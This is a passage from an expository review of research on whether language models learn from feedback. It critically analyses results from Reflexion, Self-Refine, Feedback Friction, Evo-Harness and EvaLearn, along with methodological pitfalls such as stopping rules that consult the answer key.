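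More detailed feedback doesn't always help, though. *Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop* (2026) reports tests of a Qwen model and a Llama model in TextWorld, where a player types commands to reach a goal. When a command failed, feedback that identified it worked about as well as the game's raw error output. Adding a list of valid alternatives raised the success rate by 42 to 44 percentage points over the raw output. The gain came from the content, since presenting the list in labelled fields rather than ordinary sentences made almost no difference.

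In terms of the five-step problem, a list of valid commands makes S smaller. Knowing which step failed does little to help a player that doesn't know which commands the game would accept instead. The list also nearly gives the answer away, at least when only a few commands are valid.

### The source of the feedback

A one-word verdict has the same content whether it comes from the model itself, a judge model, a test program or a human expert, but the information it is based on differs.

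A model that judges its own answer has only the knowledge that produced the answer, though it may notice a mistake on a second reading. A separate judge model may miss different errors, and a rubric or an answer key gives it information the first model lacked. A test program is consistent, but it can only detect the faults its tests cover. A human expert can notice that the model misinterpreted the question, but expert review is much slower and more expensive.

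In *Seq@K*, Yen, Yang and colleagues (2026) distinguish three types of feedback, partly by source: a bare pass or fail, the raw output of whatever checked the answer, and a critique written by a language model. They point out that the raw output of a test can include the expected result. A report of a failed test may therefore look like a description of a mistake but also contain the answer.

The theory suggests that self-generated feedback should be especially risky. If a model misreads a requirement when it answers, it will probably misread it again when it grades the answer, and because such errors are systematic, they don't average out.

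*Evo-Harness* (Wei, Shi and colleagues, 2026) compared feedback from different sources and at different levels of detail in a carry-over experiment with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The model worked through a series of different tasks while its weights stayed the same. After a failure, it wrote a short lesson based on the full record of its attempt and the feedback. It then merged these lessons into written instructions, some of which went into the prompt for later tasks.

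The experiment used two benchmarks. CL-Bench has 1,899 tasks that involve applying specialist knowledge, rules and procedures, and a judge marks the answers against a rubric. SWE-bench Lite has 300 real bug reports and feature requests from software projects, and test programs check the model's changes to the code. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved.

| Feedback used to write the lessons | CL-Bench | SWE-bench Lite |
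|---|---|---|
| None, and no lessons | 29.54 | 63.67 |
| The model's own judgement of its attempt | 27.96 | 61.67 |
| Pass or fail from the grader | 29.86 | 67.33 |
| Diagnostics, such as error messages, grader output and failed tests | 34.02 | 67.00 |

On CL-Bench, diagnostic feedback added 4.5 points, or about 85 tasks, while pass-or-fail feedback added about 6 tasks. With 1,899 tasks, the sampling error of each score is about 1 point, so the gain from diagnostics is unlikely to be due to chance.

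The SWE-bench Lite results are less certain. The difference between 67.33% and 67.00% is one task out of 300, and the sampling error of each score is nearly 3 points. The experiment shows no advantage for diagnostics there, but it can't exclude a small one. Self-generated feedback lowered the score by six tasks, which could also be chance. The evidence against it is a little stronger because it also lowered the CL-Bench score by about 30 tasks.

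Wei and colleagues suggest that detailed error messages may have tied the lessons too closely to individual software tasks. Another possible explanation is that the diagnostics added little new information, because the record of each attempt included the output of the model's tools and may already have contained error messages. By contrast, an answer on CL-Bench produces no error message, and the model can't see which requirement it missed without the grader's comments.

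The effect of diagnostics also depended on the type of task. They raised the score on CL-Bench's procedural tasks from 34.0% to 43.8%, but the score on its tasks about discovering patterns from data fell from 20.6% to 18.1%. A procedure can often be reused in the next task, whereas a pattern found in one dataset may be misleading in another. Some of the lessons on CL-Bench concerned constraints on the output, so part of the gain may have come from learning the graders' requirements, much as few-shot examples can convey a labelling convention.

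Feedback that helps one model can distract another. Under the same method, the open models Kimi-K2.5 and GPT-OSS gained only about 1 point each from the lessons on CL-Bench. In a separate comparison on SWE-bench Lite, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 58.0% of tasks without lessons, 55.3% with lessons it had compiled itself and 55.7% with lessons compiled by the stronger Claude Opus 4.7.

### A verdict compared with the right answer

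*Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) compares feedback at the two ends of the range, a single bit and the full answer. The tasks come from the banking part of τ-bench, where a model acts as a customer service agent and another model plays the customer. The agent must find the bank's rules in about 700 policy documents and then take the right actions. It succeeds if the bank's database ends up in the correct state.

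The agent, Mistral Large, attempted each of 97 tasks four times. In the first condition, it had no memory of earlier attempts. In the second, it learned after each conversation whether it had succeeded, then wrote a lesson to a searchable memory. On a failed task, this lesson could only describe what to avoid. In the third, the agent also received the correct sequence of actions after a failure, and a comparison with its own actions. The evaluation program supplied this correction, which stands in for the answer a human expert might give after reviewing a case.

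| Mistral Large | No memory | Verdict only | Verdict and right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average success rate over four attempts | 6.4% | 10.3% | 17.0% |
| Tasks solved on the first attempt | 6 | 5 | 9 |
| Tasks solved at least once | 13 | 16 | 32 |
| Solved among the 84 tasks never solved without memory | 0 | 5 | 22 |

Feedback that gave the right answer raised average success by 6.7 points more than feedback that gave the verdict (95% interval 2.3 to 11.1). Feedback that gave the verdict raised it by 3.9 points over no memory (interval 0.8 to 7.2).

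The five newly solved tasks in the verdict condition are weak evidence of learning. Tablan and colleagues counted a task as hard if one run without memory failed to solve it, so a second such run would probably have solved a few of the 84 hard tasks by luck. Luck is a much less plausible explanation for 22 newly solved tasks.

After solving a task on one attempt, the agent solved it again on the next 88% of the time with the verdict alone and 65% of the time with the right answer. This gap doesn't show that lessons from the right answer are less durable, because the two percentages cover different tasks. Most tasks solved with the verdict alone were ones the agent could also solve without memory, while the tasks solved with the right answer included many harder ones.

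It is more surprising that the right answer helped so little. In Xu and colleagues' example, a learner that has seen all the correct steps succeeds on the next attempt. Mistral Large solved only 23 of the 97 tasks on its fourth attempt, although it had received the correct actions after every earlier failure. By then it had reduced each correction to one rule of the form "when this happens, do that". It no longer had the actions themselves, and had to search for the rule and recognise that it applied. Much of the information was lost in this process. The simulated customer could also behave differently each time.

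Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, a stronger model, lost less. It went from 26 solved tasks on its first attempt to 48 on its fourth when it received the right answers. To save money, Tablan and colleagues did not test it with the verdict alone. Mistral Large solved 28.9% of attempts with Sonnet's finished memory, compared with 23.7% on its fourth attempt with its own memory, even though both memories came from the same kind of correction.

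It is less clear whether the agents learned anything beyond these tasks. Tablan and colleagues argue that the memory didn't merely store answers, because the rules were general and one model could use another's. But the second model worked on the same 97 tasks, so stored answers would also have helped it.

The agent with memory attempted every task once before repeating any, so by the later tasks its memory already held lessons from many others. It still did about as well on first attempts as the agent without memory. The feedback therefore helped with the tasks it concerned but hardly at all with new ones, which may be because each task depends on a different bank rule. Tablan and colleagues ran each condition only once, and they work for the company that makes the memory system.

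A correct verdict can even lower performance if the model handles its record of failures badly. *Evo-Memory* (Wei, Sachdeva and colleagues, 2025) tested agents that retrieve similar past attempts, each labelled as a success or a failure. One experiment is presented as a test of feedback, but it varies which attempts go into memory. When failed attempts were stored along with successful ones, the success rate of a simple retrieval method with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 59% to 25% on simulated household tasks. A method that let the model discard unhelpful memories fell only from 66% to 57%. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the simple method rose slightly from 74% to 76% on the household tasks but fell from 46% to 27% on simulated science experiments. Success rates probably fell because the agent retrieves only a few past attempts at a time, so a failure can take the place of a success that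 it could have imitated.

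## Feedback followed by another attempt at the same problem

A retry after feedback works as a loop:

```
answer = model(problem)
repeat up to N times:
    verdict = grade(answer)
    if the stopping rule applies: leave the loop
    feedback = comment(problem, answer, verdict)
    answer = model(problem, all earlier answers and feedback)
score the last answer
```

The tester decides who grades the answers, what the feedback contains and when the model stops retrying. Changing only the stopping rule can turn a loss in performance into a gain.

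### Self-Refine and Reflexion

Two methods from 2023 are early forms of this loop. In *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023), the same model writes a draft, comments on it, and rewrites it with all its earlier drafts and comments in the prompt. In one example, the first draft of a program adds up the numbers from 1 to N one at a time. The model comments that this is slow and suggests the formula N(N + 1)/2, which it uses in the next draft. The loop ends after a fixed number of rounds, at most four in the paper's tests, or when the model's comments indicate that the draft is good enough.

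Madaan and colleagues report that scores rose after refinement by about 20 points on average across seven tasks and three OpenAI models. This average overstates the benefit because some of the scores are shares of head-to-head comparisons. In dialogue writing, evaluators preferred GPT-4's refined replies 74.6% of the time and its first drafts 25.4% of the time. The paper counts the difference between the two shares as a gain of 49 points, but two equally good sets of replies would have scored 50% each.

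Accuracy on math word problems hardly improved, rising from 92.9% to 93.1% for GPT-4 and staying at 64.1% for GPT-3.5. The models failed to detect their own mistakes. ChatGPT's comment on its own solution was "everything looks good" in 94% of cases. When an outside source identified the wrong answers, the gain rose to 5 points or more.

Some of the other gains came from information that the first prompt had left out. GPT-4's score rose from 15% to 45% on a task that involved writing a text using 20 to 30 given words. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) noticed that the original prompt didn't clearly tell the model to use all the words, and that this became clear only in the feedback prompt, which asked it to look for missing ones. When they added the requirement to the first prompt, single drafts from GPT-3.5 did better than the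 refined drafts in the original experiment, and refining them made them worse.

*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) divides the loop into three roles. An actor attempts the task, an evaluator scores the attempt, and a third model writes a short reflection on what went wrong. The actor reads up to three of these reflections before it tries again. In one simulated household task, the agent had to examine a mug under a desk lamp, but it picked up the mug and failed to use the lamp. Its reflection recorded which desk the lamp was on, and on the next attempt the agent went straight to that desk and succeeded.

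The evaluator differed from task to task. For HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles, it compared each answer with the correct one, which made this oracle feedback. For programming, the model wrote up to six tests of its own and never saw the official ones. With this method, GPT-4's score rose from 80.1% to 91.0% on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, but fell from 80.1% to 77.1% on a similar set called MBPP. Shinn and colleagues attributed the difference to the quality of the tests. Of the programs that passed the model's own tests, 1.4% were wrong on HumanEval and 16.3% on MBPP. When a wrong program passes, the loop ends before the model can fix it.

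"Reflexion: Language Agents with Verbal Reinforcement Learning" also tested the loop with parts removed, on 50 hard Rust programming problems. GPT-4 solved 60% of them in one attempt and 68% with both tests and reflections. With tests but no reflections it stayed at 60%, and with reflections but no tests it fell to 52%. Each difference from 60% is only four problems, so the numbers are rough, but the drop has a plausible cause. Without tests, the model couldn't tell when its program was already correct and kept editing it.

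### How a retry gives away the answer

A request to try again can reveal that the last answer was wrong, which is a large part of the solution to a multiple-choice question. Suppose a guesser who knows nothing about the subject answers a question with four options, hears only "wrong, try again" after each miss, and never repeats an option. The correct option is equally likely to be any of the four picks, so the guesser has a 25% chance of finding it by the first attempt, 50% by the second, 75% by the third and 100% by the fourth.

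Huang and colleagues used this kind of guesser to check an earlier claim that reflection greatly improves scores on CommonSenseQA, which has five options per question. If a share x of the answers is already correct and r untried options remain for each of the others, one more guess raises accuracy to

$$x + \frac{1 - x}{r}$$

GPT-3.5 answered 75.8% of the questions correctly at first. Guessing randomly among the four remaining options on the questions it missed would raise that to 81.9%, and a second guess among the last three would raise it to 87.9%. Two rounds of the model's own reflection raised it to 89.7%, barely better than guessing. GPT-4 started at 82.0% and reached 85.5% with reflection, but random guessing would have raised it to 91.0%.

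The loop in that experiment also ended as soon as the answer matched the answer key, so the model could not change a correct answer. Suppose a model gets 70 of 100 problems right. When it reconsiders all 100, it corrects 6 wrong answers but changes 7 right ones to wrong, which leaves it with 69. If the tester lets it reconsider only the 30 wrong answers, it keeps all 70 right answers and finishes with 76. The model is no better at correcting itself in the second case; its score is higher because the tester used the answer key to decide which answers it could change.

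Huang and colleagues tested both versions of the loop with the same models and up to two rounds of reflection. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

| Model and test | One attempt | Stopping when correct | Without the answer key |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 41.8 |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0 | 29.0 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 89.0 |
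| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0 | 59.0 | 43.0 |

All six gains became losses. Some of the losses are small, and GPT-4 answered only 100 or 200 questions per test, but the direction is the same in all six comparisons. GPT-3.5's large loss on CommonSenseQA probably came largely from prompting the model to find problems with its answer. The wrong options in that test often look relevant to the question, so the model could easily switch from a correct answer to a wrong one.

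These models are from 2023, and reasoning models now criticise and revise their work before answering. The table is therefore poor evidence of what current models can do, but the flaw in the stopping rule doesn't depend on the model.

### Comparing feedback with blind retries

Since extra attempts alone raise scores, the natural control is to sample independent answers and count a problem as solved if any of them is correct. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so

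$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1 - p)^k$$

If each attempt succeeds with probability p = 0.3, three independent attempts without feedback have a 1 − 0.7³ = 65.7% chance of producing at least one correct answer. A loop that allows three attempts and stops at the first correct one must exceed 65.7% before any improvement can be attributed to the feedback. The table shows how quickly this baseline rises, in per cent.

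| Attempts | Blind attempts, p = 0.3 | Blind guesses among four options | Guesses among four options, no repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 |
| 2 | 51.0 | 43.8 | 50.0 |
| 3 | 65.7 | 57.8 | 75.0 |
| 4 | 76.0 | 68.4 | 100.0 |

For multiple-choice questions the last column is the fairer comparison, because independent samples waste attempts on options that have already failed.

The formula applies to one problem at a time. Suppose a model solves each problem in half of a test with probability 0.6 and can never solve the rest. Its average score is 30%, and three blind attempts raise it to 46.8%, whereas applying the formula to the average would give 65.7%. A tester therefore has to estimate pass@k for each problem and then average the estimates. If 3 out of 10 samples for a problem are correct, 35 of the 120 possible groups of three samples contain no correct answer, so the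 estimate is 70.8%. Putting 0.3 into the formula instead gives 65.7%, and this method underestimates pass@k on average.

Shinn and colleagues ran blind retries on HotpotQA, and the model never solved a question it had failed at first. Luck therefore can't explain the gain from reflection, which was 14 points when the model also received the relevant Wikipedia text. In another run, they put the model's last attempt in the prompt without a written reflection. The full method scored 8 points higher, a difference of 8 questions out of 100. This is the best estimate in the paper of what the reflections themselves contributed, because both versions had the same access to the correct answers.

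Two methods can make the same number of attempts and still use different amounts of computation. *A Survey on Test-Time Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) classes Self-Refine among the methods that use more computation to get a better answer. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, two rounds of reflection produced three answers but took five calls to the model, because the model also had to write two critiques.

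Without an answer key, nobody can pick the correct sample out of several, so pass@k is the wrong comparison. A fairer comparison is to sample several answers and take the most common. Huang and colleagues found that having copies of a model debate each other did no better than this method when both used the same number of responses.

Another control keeps the same loop but reduces the feedback to "wrong". Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) built this into MINT, a benchmark of 586 problems in reasoning, programming and household tasks. A model has up to five turns, in which it can run Python code and propose at most two solutions. In the basic version, a model whose first solution fails is told only that the solution is wrong. In the other version, GPT-4, acting as a helpful user, also comments on the model's work. These comments raised the success rates of the models tested by 2 to 17 percentage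 points. Both versions allow two solutions and stop at a correct one, so neither the second try nor the stopping rule can explain the gain.

GPT-4 was also by far the strongest solver, solving 69.5% of the problems without comments, so its comments may have included parts of its own solutions. That can't be the whole explanation, because CodeLlama-34B-Instruct, which was poor at solving the problems, wrote comments that helped the stronger GPT-3.5. Wang and colleagues had removed multiple-choice questions with fewer than four options because a guesser does well on them. But with two attempts, a guesser still gets half of the four-option questions right.

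MINT also showed that a model's score with one turn can be a poor predictor of its score with more turns. With one turn, Anthropic's Claude 2 solved 26.4% of the problems and the smaller Claude Instant solved 12.1%. With five turns, Claude Instant solved 45.9% and Claude 2 solved 39.9%. GPT-4 gave no comments in these runs, so most of what the models could learn in the extra turns came from running code.

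### When the feedback is nearly perfect

If a model improves little after feedback, the feedback may have been bad or the model may have failed to use it. In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried to separate these explanations by making the feedback as good as possible. The solvers were three Llama models (Llama-3.3-70B, Llama-4-Scout and Llama-4-Maverick) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with and without extended thinking. After each wrong answer, GPT-4.1 mini wrote feedback with access to the correct answer, the full record of earlier attempts and, for some of the tests, a complete worked solution. The solver then tried again, for up to ten rounds, stopping once it answered correctly.

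The nine tests ranged from competition mathematics and graduate-level science to trivia and the multiplication of five-digit numbers. To keep answers out of the feedback, Jiang and colleagues instructed GPT-4.1 mini not to reveal them and used a program to replace any that still appeared with "[masked]". The program masked the letter of the correct option in all its usual forms on multiple-choice questions, and every accepted spelling of the answer on trivia questions. In ordinary multiplication, it also hid the partial products, since a model that had them would only need to add them.

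Despite this, the feedback inevitably reveals that the last answer was wrong. GPQA, the science test, has four options per question, so a model could try them all within ten rounds.

Accuracy usually rose quickly over the first two to four rounds and much more slowly after that. Jiang and colleagues compared the final scores with a target accuracy, which a model would reach if it used all the feedback it received. Even the best models ended 15 to 25 points below the target on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, and 3 to 8 points below it on GPQA. Claude 3.7 with extended thinking started at about 50% on AIME, compared with 20 to 35% for the others, but it also levelled off below the target. Both versions of Claude became nearly perfect at ordinary five-digit multiplication, but no model got above 20% on a base-16 version.

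The detailed feedback helped. After ten rounds, Llama-4-Maverick had solved 73.3% of the 30 AIME problems with it, compared with 46.6% when it was told only that its answer was wrong, a difference of 8 problems. The difference was also 8 problems for Llama-3.3, and it was 10 for Llama-4-Scout. The experiment had no blind retries, but both conditions used the same number of attempts and the same stopping rule, so the gains come from what the feedback contained. The feedback included steps from the worked solution, so a solver could have finished a solution that it couldn't have found on its own.

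Random guessing without repeats would have reached 100% on GPQA by the fourth round, so Maverick's scores of 96.5% with detailed feedback and about 86% with "wrong" alone are less impressive than they would be on a normal GPQA test. Jiang and colleagues found that the models often kept returning to one or two options, even after learning that these were wrong. The points a model loses here therefore measure how often it repeats itself, and are weak evidence of how much science it knows.

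### Why some errors remain

Jiang and colleagues used OpenAI's o4-mini to sort the problems Claude had not solved after ten rounds by the cause of the error. Two people checked samples of its labels and agreed with 96% of them. The table gives the percentage of Claude's remaining errors due to each main cause, for Claude 3.7 without and with extended thinking. It omits other causes, such as an answer in the wrong format, which together accounted for at most 7.4% of the errors on any test.

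| Test | Solver did not use the feedback | The same, with extended thinking | Feedback was poor | The same, with extended thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro | 64.6 | 62.8 | 28.0 | 30.8 |
| GPQA | 100 | 85.7 | 0 | 14.3 |
| TriviaQA | 72.4 | 71.7 | 25.0 | 28.3 |
| AIME 2024 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |

Failure to use the feedback, which Jiang and colleagues call feedback resistance, is the largest category in every case. The figures of 100% are based on few problems, because AIME has only 30 and the models had already solved many of them by then.

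"Resistance" may also cover several kinds of failure. One printed example is a question about which crop began the Third Agricultural Revolution. Llama-4-Scout answered wheat, and the feedback hinted at another cereal without naming it. Scout answered wheat again, with much the same reasoning. It certainly didn't follow the feedback, but the hint was vague and wheat isn't an absurd answer.

The base-16 multiplication is different because the masking program hid only the final sum and left the partial products visible, so a solver with good feedback mainly had to add numbers in base 16. A model may accept the correction and still get the addition wrong. The instructions to o4-mini included a label for problems that were too complicated for the solver, but the published breakdown has no such category, so some of the "resistant" cases could be problems the solver couldn't solve even with help.

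Jiang and colleagues tested four possible causes and found little support for any of them:

- **Confidence.** They measured how probable the model considered the words of its first answer. This predicted whether the first answer was right, but not how much the model improved afterwards.
- **Familiarity.** On questions about well-known and obscure subjects, ranked by Wikipedia page views, they found no consistent pattern.
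- **Complexity.** Llama-4-Scout improved more on six-digit multiplication than on five-digit multiplication, although the six-digit problems are harder.
- **Unusually hard questions.** The three Llama models mostly failed on different questions. Of all the AIME problems that at least one of them failed, all three failed 36%, and on GPQA the figure was 7%.

The last result is weaker than the others because Maverick had failures left on only 3.5% of GPQA, so the three models could not have many in common.

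Making the models' answers more random from round to round helped very little. A more forceful method sampled 25 answers from the solver each time, discarded any that had already failed, and picked one of the rest at random. This raised scores on both multiple-choice and open questions, as expected if repetition is a large part of the problem. Scores still fell short of the target, so for some questions the correct answer was apparently rare or absent even among 25 samples.

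### Training a model to use feedback

If using feedback is a skill, developers may be able to train it. In *Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback*, Klissarov, Cook and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind did this by turning ordinary mathematics problems into lessons with a student and a teacher. Both can be copies of the same model, but only the teacher is given the solution. The student answers, the teacher comments on any mistake without giving the answer, and the student tries again. The student earns a reward of 1 if it reaches the correct answer within the allowed number of turns and 0 otherwise. Training then adjusts the student's weights to make rewarded conversations more likely.

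Before training any models, the researchers tested GPT-5 and three Gemini 2.5 models with a teacher on four sets of hard problems. All four models left many problems unsolved after several rounds. GPT-5 gained more from the feedback than Gemini 2.5 Pro, even on a mathematics test where their first answers were about equally accurate. As in MINT, a model's first score was not enough to predict its later performance.

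They then trained Gemini 2.5 Flash on mathematics and tested it on other subjects, again with a teacher. A control version was trained on mathematics problems in the ordinary way, with one attempt at each problem and no teacher. The table gives the percentage of problems solved over several rounds of feedback.

| Test | Before training | Trained on single attempts | Trained with a teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
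| ARC-AGI (abstract puzzles) | 20.5 | 20.5 | 23.6 |
| Codeforces (competitive programming) | 33.3 | 32.8 | 37.0 |
| Linguini (linguistic puzzles) | 42.0 | 42.4 | 56.0 |

The ordinary training made almost no difference, so more practice at mathematics doesn't explain the gains. Linguini improved by 14 points, but the other two improved by only 3 to 4.

In one printed example, the untrained and trained models both had to work out how the solution of a differential equation behaves far from the origin. The untrained model answered −1/(x − t), and the teacher said its mistake was probably assuming that the solution was small. The model wrote "stick with my answer" and repeated it. After another hint, it gave the same answer a third time, without any reasoning. The trained model began with the same wrong answer, tried a different one after the first hint, and found the correct one, 1 + 1/√(x −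 t), after the second.

The trained model may have had help with that, since its reasoning mentions a hint to reconsider whether the solution tends to 1, which is the leading part of the answer. Klissarov and colleagues searched for leaks with a text-matching program and a judge model, and found that the teacher had revealed the solution in 0.3% of cases, but a hint that gives away half of a solution could pass both checks.

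A more basic question is whether the model learned to use the feedback's content or just to stop repeating itself. The reward is the same whichever turn produces the correct answer, so training encourages the model to try something new after a failure. This would solve more problems over several rounds even if the model ignored the teacher's explanations. Testing the trained model with "wrong" as the only feedback would help show which it learned.

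Results from tasks without a teacher suggest that the training taught the model something more general than following hints. The model's score rose from 75.0% to 87.5% on maze navigation and from 53% to 72% on a word-grouping puzzle, but fell from 21.3% to 18.7% on code editing.

Klissarov and colleagues also trained a model to predict the teacher's comments without seeing the solution. The model could then criticise its own answers, and it did better with its own criticism than with comments from the teacher, who had seen the solution. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 lacked this ability to improve through self-criticism in Huang and colleagues' tests, though the comparison holds only if the answer key is not used to decide when the model stops.

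## EvaLearn's comparison of examples, answer keys and graded feedback

*EvaLearn* tests carry-over from one problem to the next, so its feedback can't reveal that an answer to the scored problem was wrong, as feedback before a retry does. The benchmark is also unusual in testing the same models with no help, with solved examples, with an answer key and with graded feedback. Researchers at ByteDance Seed, an AI research group at the Chinese company ByteDance, built it with colleagues at Fudan and Nanjing universities.

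Dou and colleagues conclude that models can learn from solved problems and learn more with feedback. Seven of their nine models did better with feedback than with the answer key. But four of the nine did best with no help, and the feedback prompt also included information other than feedback.

### The problems and the judge

The benchmark has 648 problems of six types. More than half, 360, test logical reasoning, including sliding puzzles in which the model must list the moves that turn one grid of symbols into another. There are 60 problems each in summarization, extraction of key information, mathematical reasoning and sequential reasoning (such as following directions through a maze), and 48 in classification. Dou and colleagues arranged the problems in 182 sequences of seven, each containing one type of problem in random order. The sequences have 1,274 places in total, so the average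 problem appears in about two of them.

Annotators started from questions that users had sent to a model platform, kept those that a person could get better at with practice, and wrote harder variants. Three models, drawn at random from a pool of 14, then attempted each problem, and it stayed in the benchmark only if all three failed. Of the nine models that Dou and colleagues later tested, all but GPT-4o were in that pool. Because the problems were selected this way, a score of 30% doesn't mean that a model is bad at these skills in general.

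GPT-4o graded every answer, using a rubric that annotators had written for that problem. An answer scored 1 if it met every requirement in the rubric and 0 otherwise. Human annotators checked a sample of the verdicts and found more than 95% of them correct in every task type.

### What each prompt contained

All four prompts first tell the model that it is a student and name the ability that the question tests, but they differ after that.

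| Setting | Material before the question | Answers scored |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | None | 648 |
| Few-shot | Three solved problems, the same three for every question of that type | 630 |
| Answer key | Every earlier problem in the sequence, with its standard answer | 1,274 |
| Graded feedback | The same, plus the rubric for each earlier problem and the judge's evaluation of the model's answer to it | 1,274 |

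Dou and colleagues don't give the numbers in the last column, but they can be worked out from the percentages. In classification, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 64.6% zero-shot (31 out of 48), 80.0% few-shot (36 out of 45), 64.8% with the answer key (59 out of 91) and 75.8% with feedback (69 out of 91). There are 48 classification problems. The few-shot total leaves out three, evidently the ones used as examples, and the total of 91 comes from 13 sequences of seven problems. The same calculation across all six problem types gives totals of 648 for zero-shot, 630 for few-shot and 1,274 each for the answer key and feedback.

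The answer key's contents vary by task. Standard answers in mathematical and sequential reasoning average about 335 words, long enough to include the steps, so the key is closer to a set of worked examples. In logical reasoning they average 82 words, and the standard answer to a sliding puzzle is just a list of moves.

The judge's evaluation consists of a short reason and a score. In one sample from the judge's instructions, the task requires an emoji after the words "jump rope", and the answer scores zero because it has no emoji there. *EvaLearn* describes these evaluations as feedback on the model's own solutions, but the printed prompt has no place for those solutions. Unless the judge quotes the answer, the model sees the evaluation without the answer it refers to. The model can still learn the judge's criteria, but it will often be unable to trace a mistake to a step in its own working.

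### Measures of learning

The main measure is accuracy over all N = 182 sequences and M = 7 positions, where y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\mathrm{Acc} = \frac{1}{NM} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \sum_{m=1}^{M} y_{n,m}$$

To measure how fast a model improves, Dou and colleagues compute its accuracy at each position, Acc₁ to Acc₇, and fit a straight line to the seven values. The slope k of this line is the average gain per position. For seven positions, the least-squares formula reduces to

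$$k = \frac{1}{28} \sum_{m=1}^{7} (m - 4)\,\mathrm{Acc}_m$$

Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the highest slope with feedback, 2.08 percentage points per position. Its average accuracy was 35.6%, so the fitted line rises from 29.4% on the first problem to 41.8% on the seventh. The starting point is close to its zero-shot score of 28.4%, as expected, because the first problem in a sequence has nothing before it. With 182 answers at each position, the standard error of this slope is roughly 0.7 points, so the rise is probably real. It is the best evidence in the paper that a model's performance improves as feedback accumulates.

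The slope can be misleading, though. Suppose one model scores 30% on the first problem and 45% on each of the other six, because it learned everything from the first piece of feedback. Another improves steadily from 30% to 45% over the seven problems. The fast learner has the higher average accuracy, 42.9% against 37.5%, but the lower slope, 1.6 against 2.5.

Slopes for single task types are also very noisy. Dou and colleagues report that only Claude 3.7 with extended thinking showed meaningful positive learning in sequential reasoning, with a slope (k) of 1.89. But that task type has only 17 sequences, so the standard error is about 2.3.

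Another measure is the average position of the first correct answer. If pₙ is that position in sequence n, or 8 if the model solves none of the seven, then

$$P_{\text{first}} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} p_n$$

Lower scores are better, and OpenAI's o3-mini had the best, at 1.57. A model that learned nothing and had a constant 64.8% chance of solving each problem, o3-mini's overall accuracy with feedback, would average 1.54, which is slightly better. ByteDance's Doubao-1.5-Thinking-Pro came second with 1.80, although feedback lowered its accuracy. A model can do well on this measure by solving the first problem, before it has received any feedback. The conference slides for *EvaLearn* add another measure, meant to discount what the model already knew.

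### Accuracy in the four settings

The table gives overall accuracy in per cent for all nine models, ordered by zero-shot score. Doubao-1.5-Thinking-Pro, DeepSeek-R1, o3-mini and Claude 3.7 with extended thinking are reasoning models.

| Model | Zero-shot | Few-shot | Answer key | Graded feedback | Feedback minus key |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao-1.5-Thinking-Pro | 57.1 | 51.4 | 54.3 | 51.6 | −2.7 |
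| DeepSeek-R1 | 55.7 | 41.9 | 48.2 | 46.4 | −1.8 |
| o3-mini | 54.3 | 60.0 | 60.0 | 64.8 | +4.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 43.5 | 40.0 | 36.4 | 41.5 | +5.1 |
| GPT-4o | 32.6 | 32.9 | 28.3 | 32.7 | +4.4 |
| Doubao-1.5-Pro | 31.3 | 25.7 | 29.0 | 31.2 | +2.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, extended thinking | 31.2 | 30.6 | 35.2 | 37.4 | +2.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 28.4 | 31.1 | 31.1 | 35.6 | +4.5 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 23.8 | 22.5 | 24.1 | 25.5 | +1.4 |
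| Average | 39.8 | 37.3 | 38.5 | 40.7 | +2.2 |

Graded feedback produced the highest average score in EvaLearn, but only about 1 point above zero-shot prompting. The effects on individual models were much larger and went in both directions. Compared with zero-shot, feedback raised o3-mini's score by 10.5 points and lowered DeepSeek-R1's by 9.3.

Feedback looks better when compared with the answer key than with zero-shot, because the key lowered the scores of five models. Three of these (DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o and Doubao-1.5-Pro) did better with feedback than with the key, but only about as well as zero-shot or slightly worse. DeepSeek-V3, for example, scored 43.5% zero-shot, 36.4% with the key and 41.5% with feedback. Seven models did better with feedback than with the key, but only four of them scored clearly higher than they did zero-shot: o3-mini, the two versions of Claude and, by a small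 margin, Qwen.

One possible reason for the lower scores is that models copied the key's short answers and skipped their own working. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o lost most of their points in logical reasoning, where many standard answers are short. Dou and colleagues don't report the lengths of the models' answers, which would help to test this explanation.

EvaLearn also concludes that reasoning models typically learn better than other models. The overall scores don't support this. Feedback added an average of 0.5 points over zero-shot for the four reasoning models and 1.4 for the other five. Claude 3.7 Sonnet provides the closest comparison, because it appears both with and without extended thinking. It gained 6.2 points with extended thinking and 7.2 without.

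Part of EvaLearn's evidence is that reasoning models have longer runs of correct answers. The longest run in a sequence averaged 3.42 for o3-mini and 2.58 for GPT-4o. But a model that is right more often will have longer runs even if it learns nothing during the sequence.

### How the ranking changes

With zero-shot prompting, DeepSeek-R1 leads o3-mini by 1.4 points, which is small enough to be chance. With graded feedback, o3-mini leads by 18.4 points, because its score rises and R1's falls by about the same amount.

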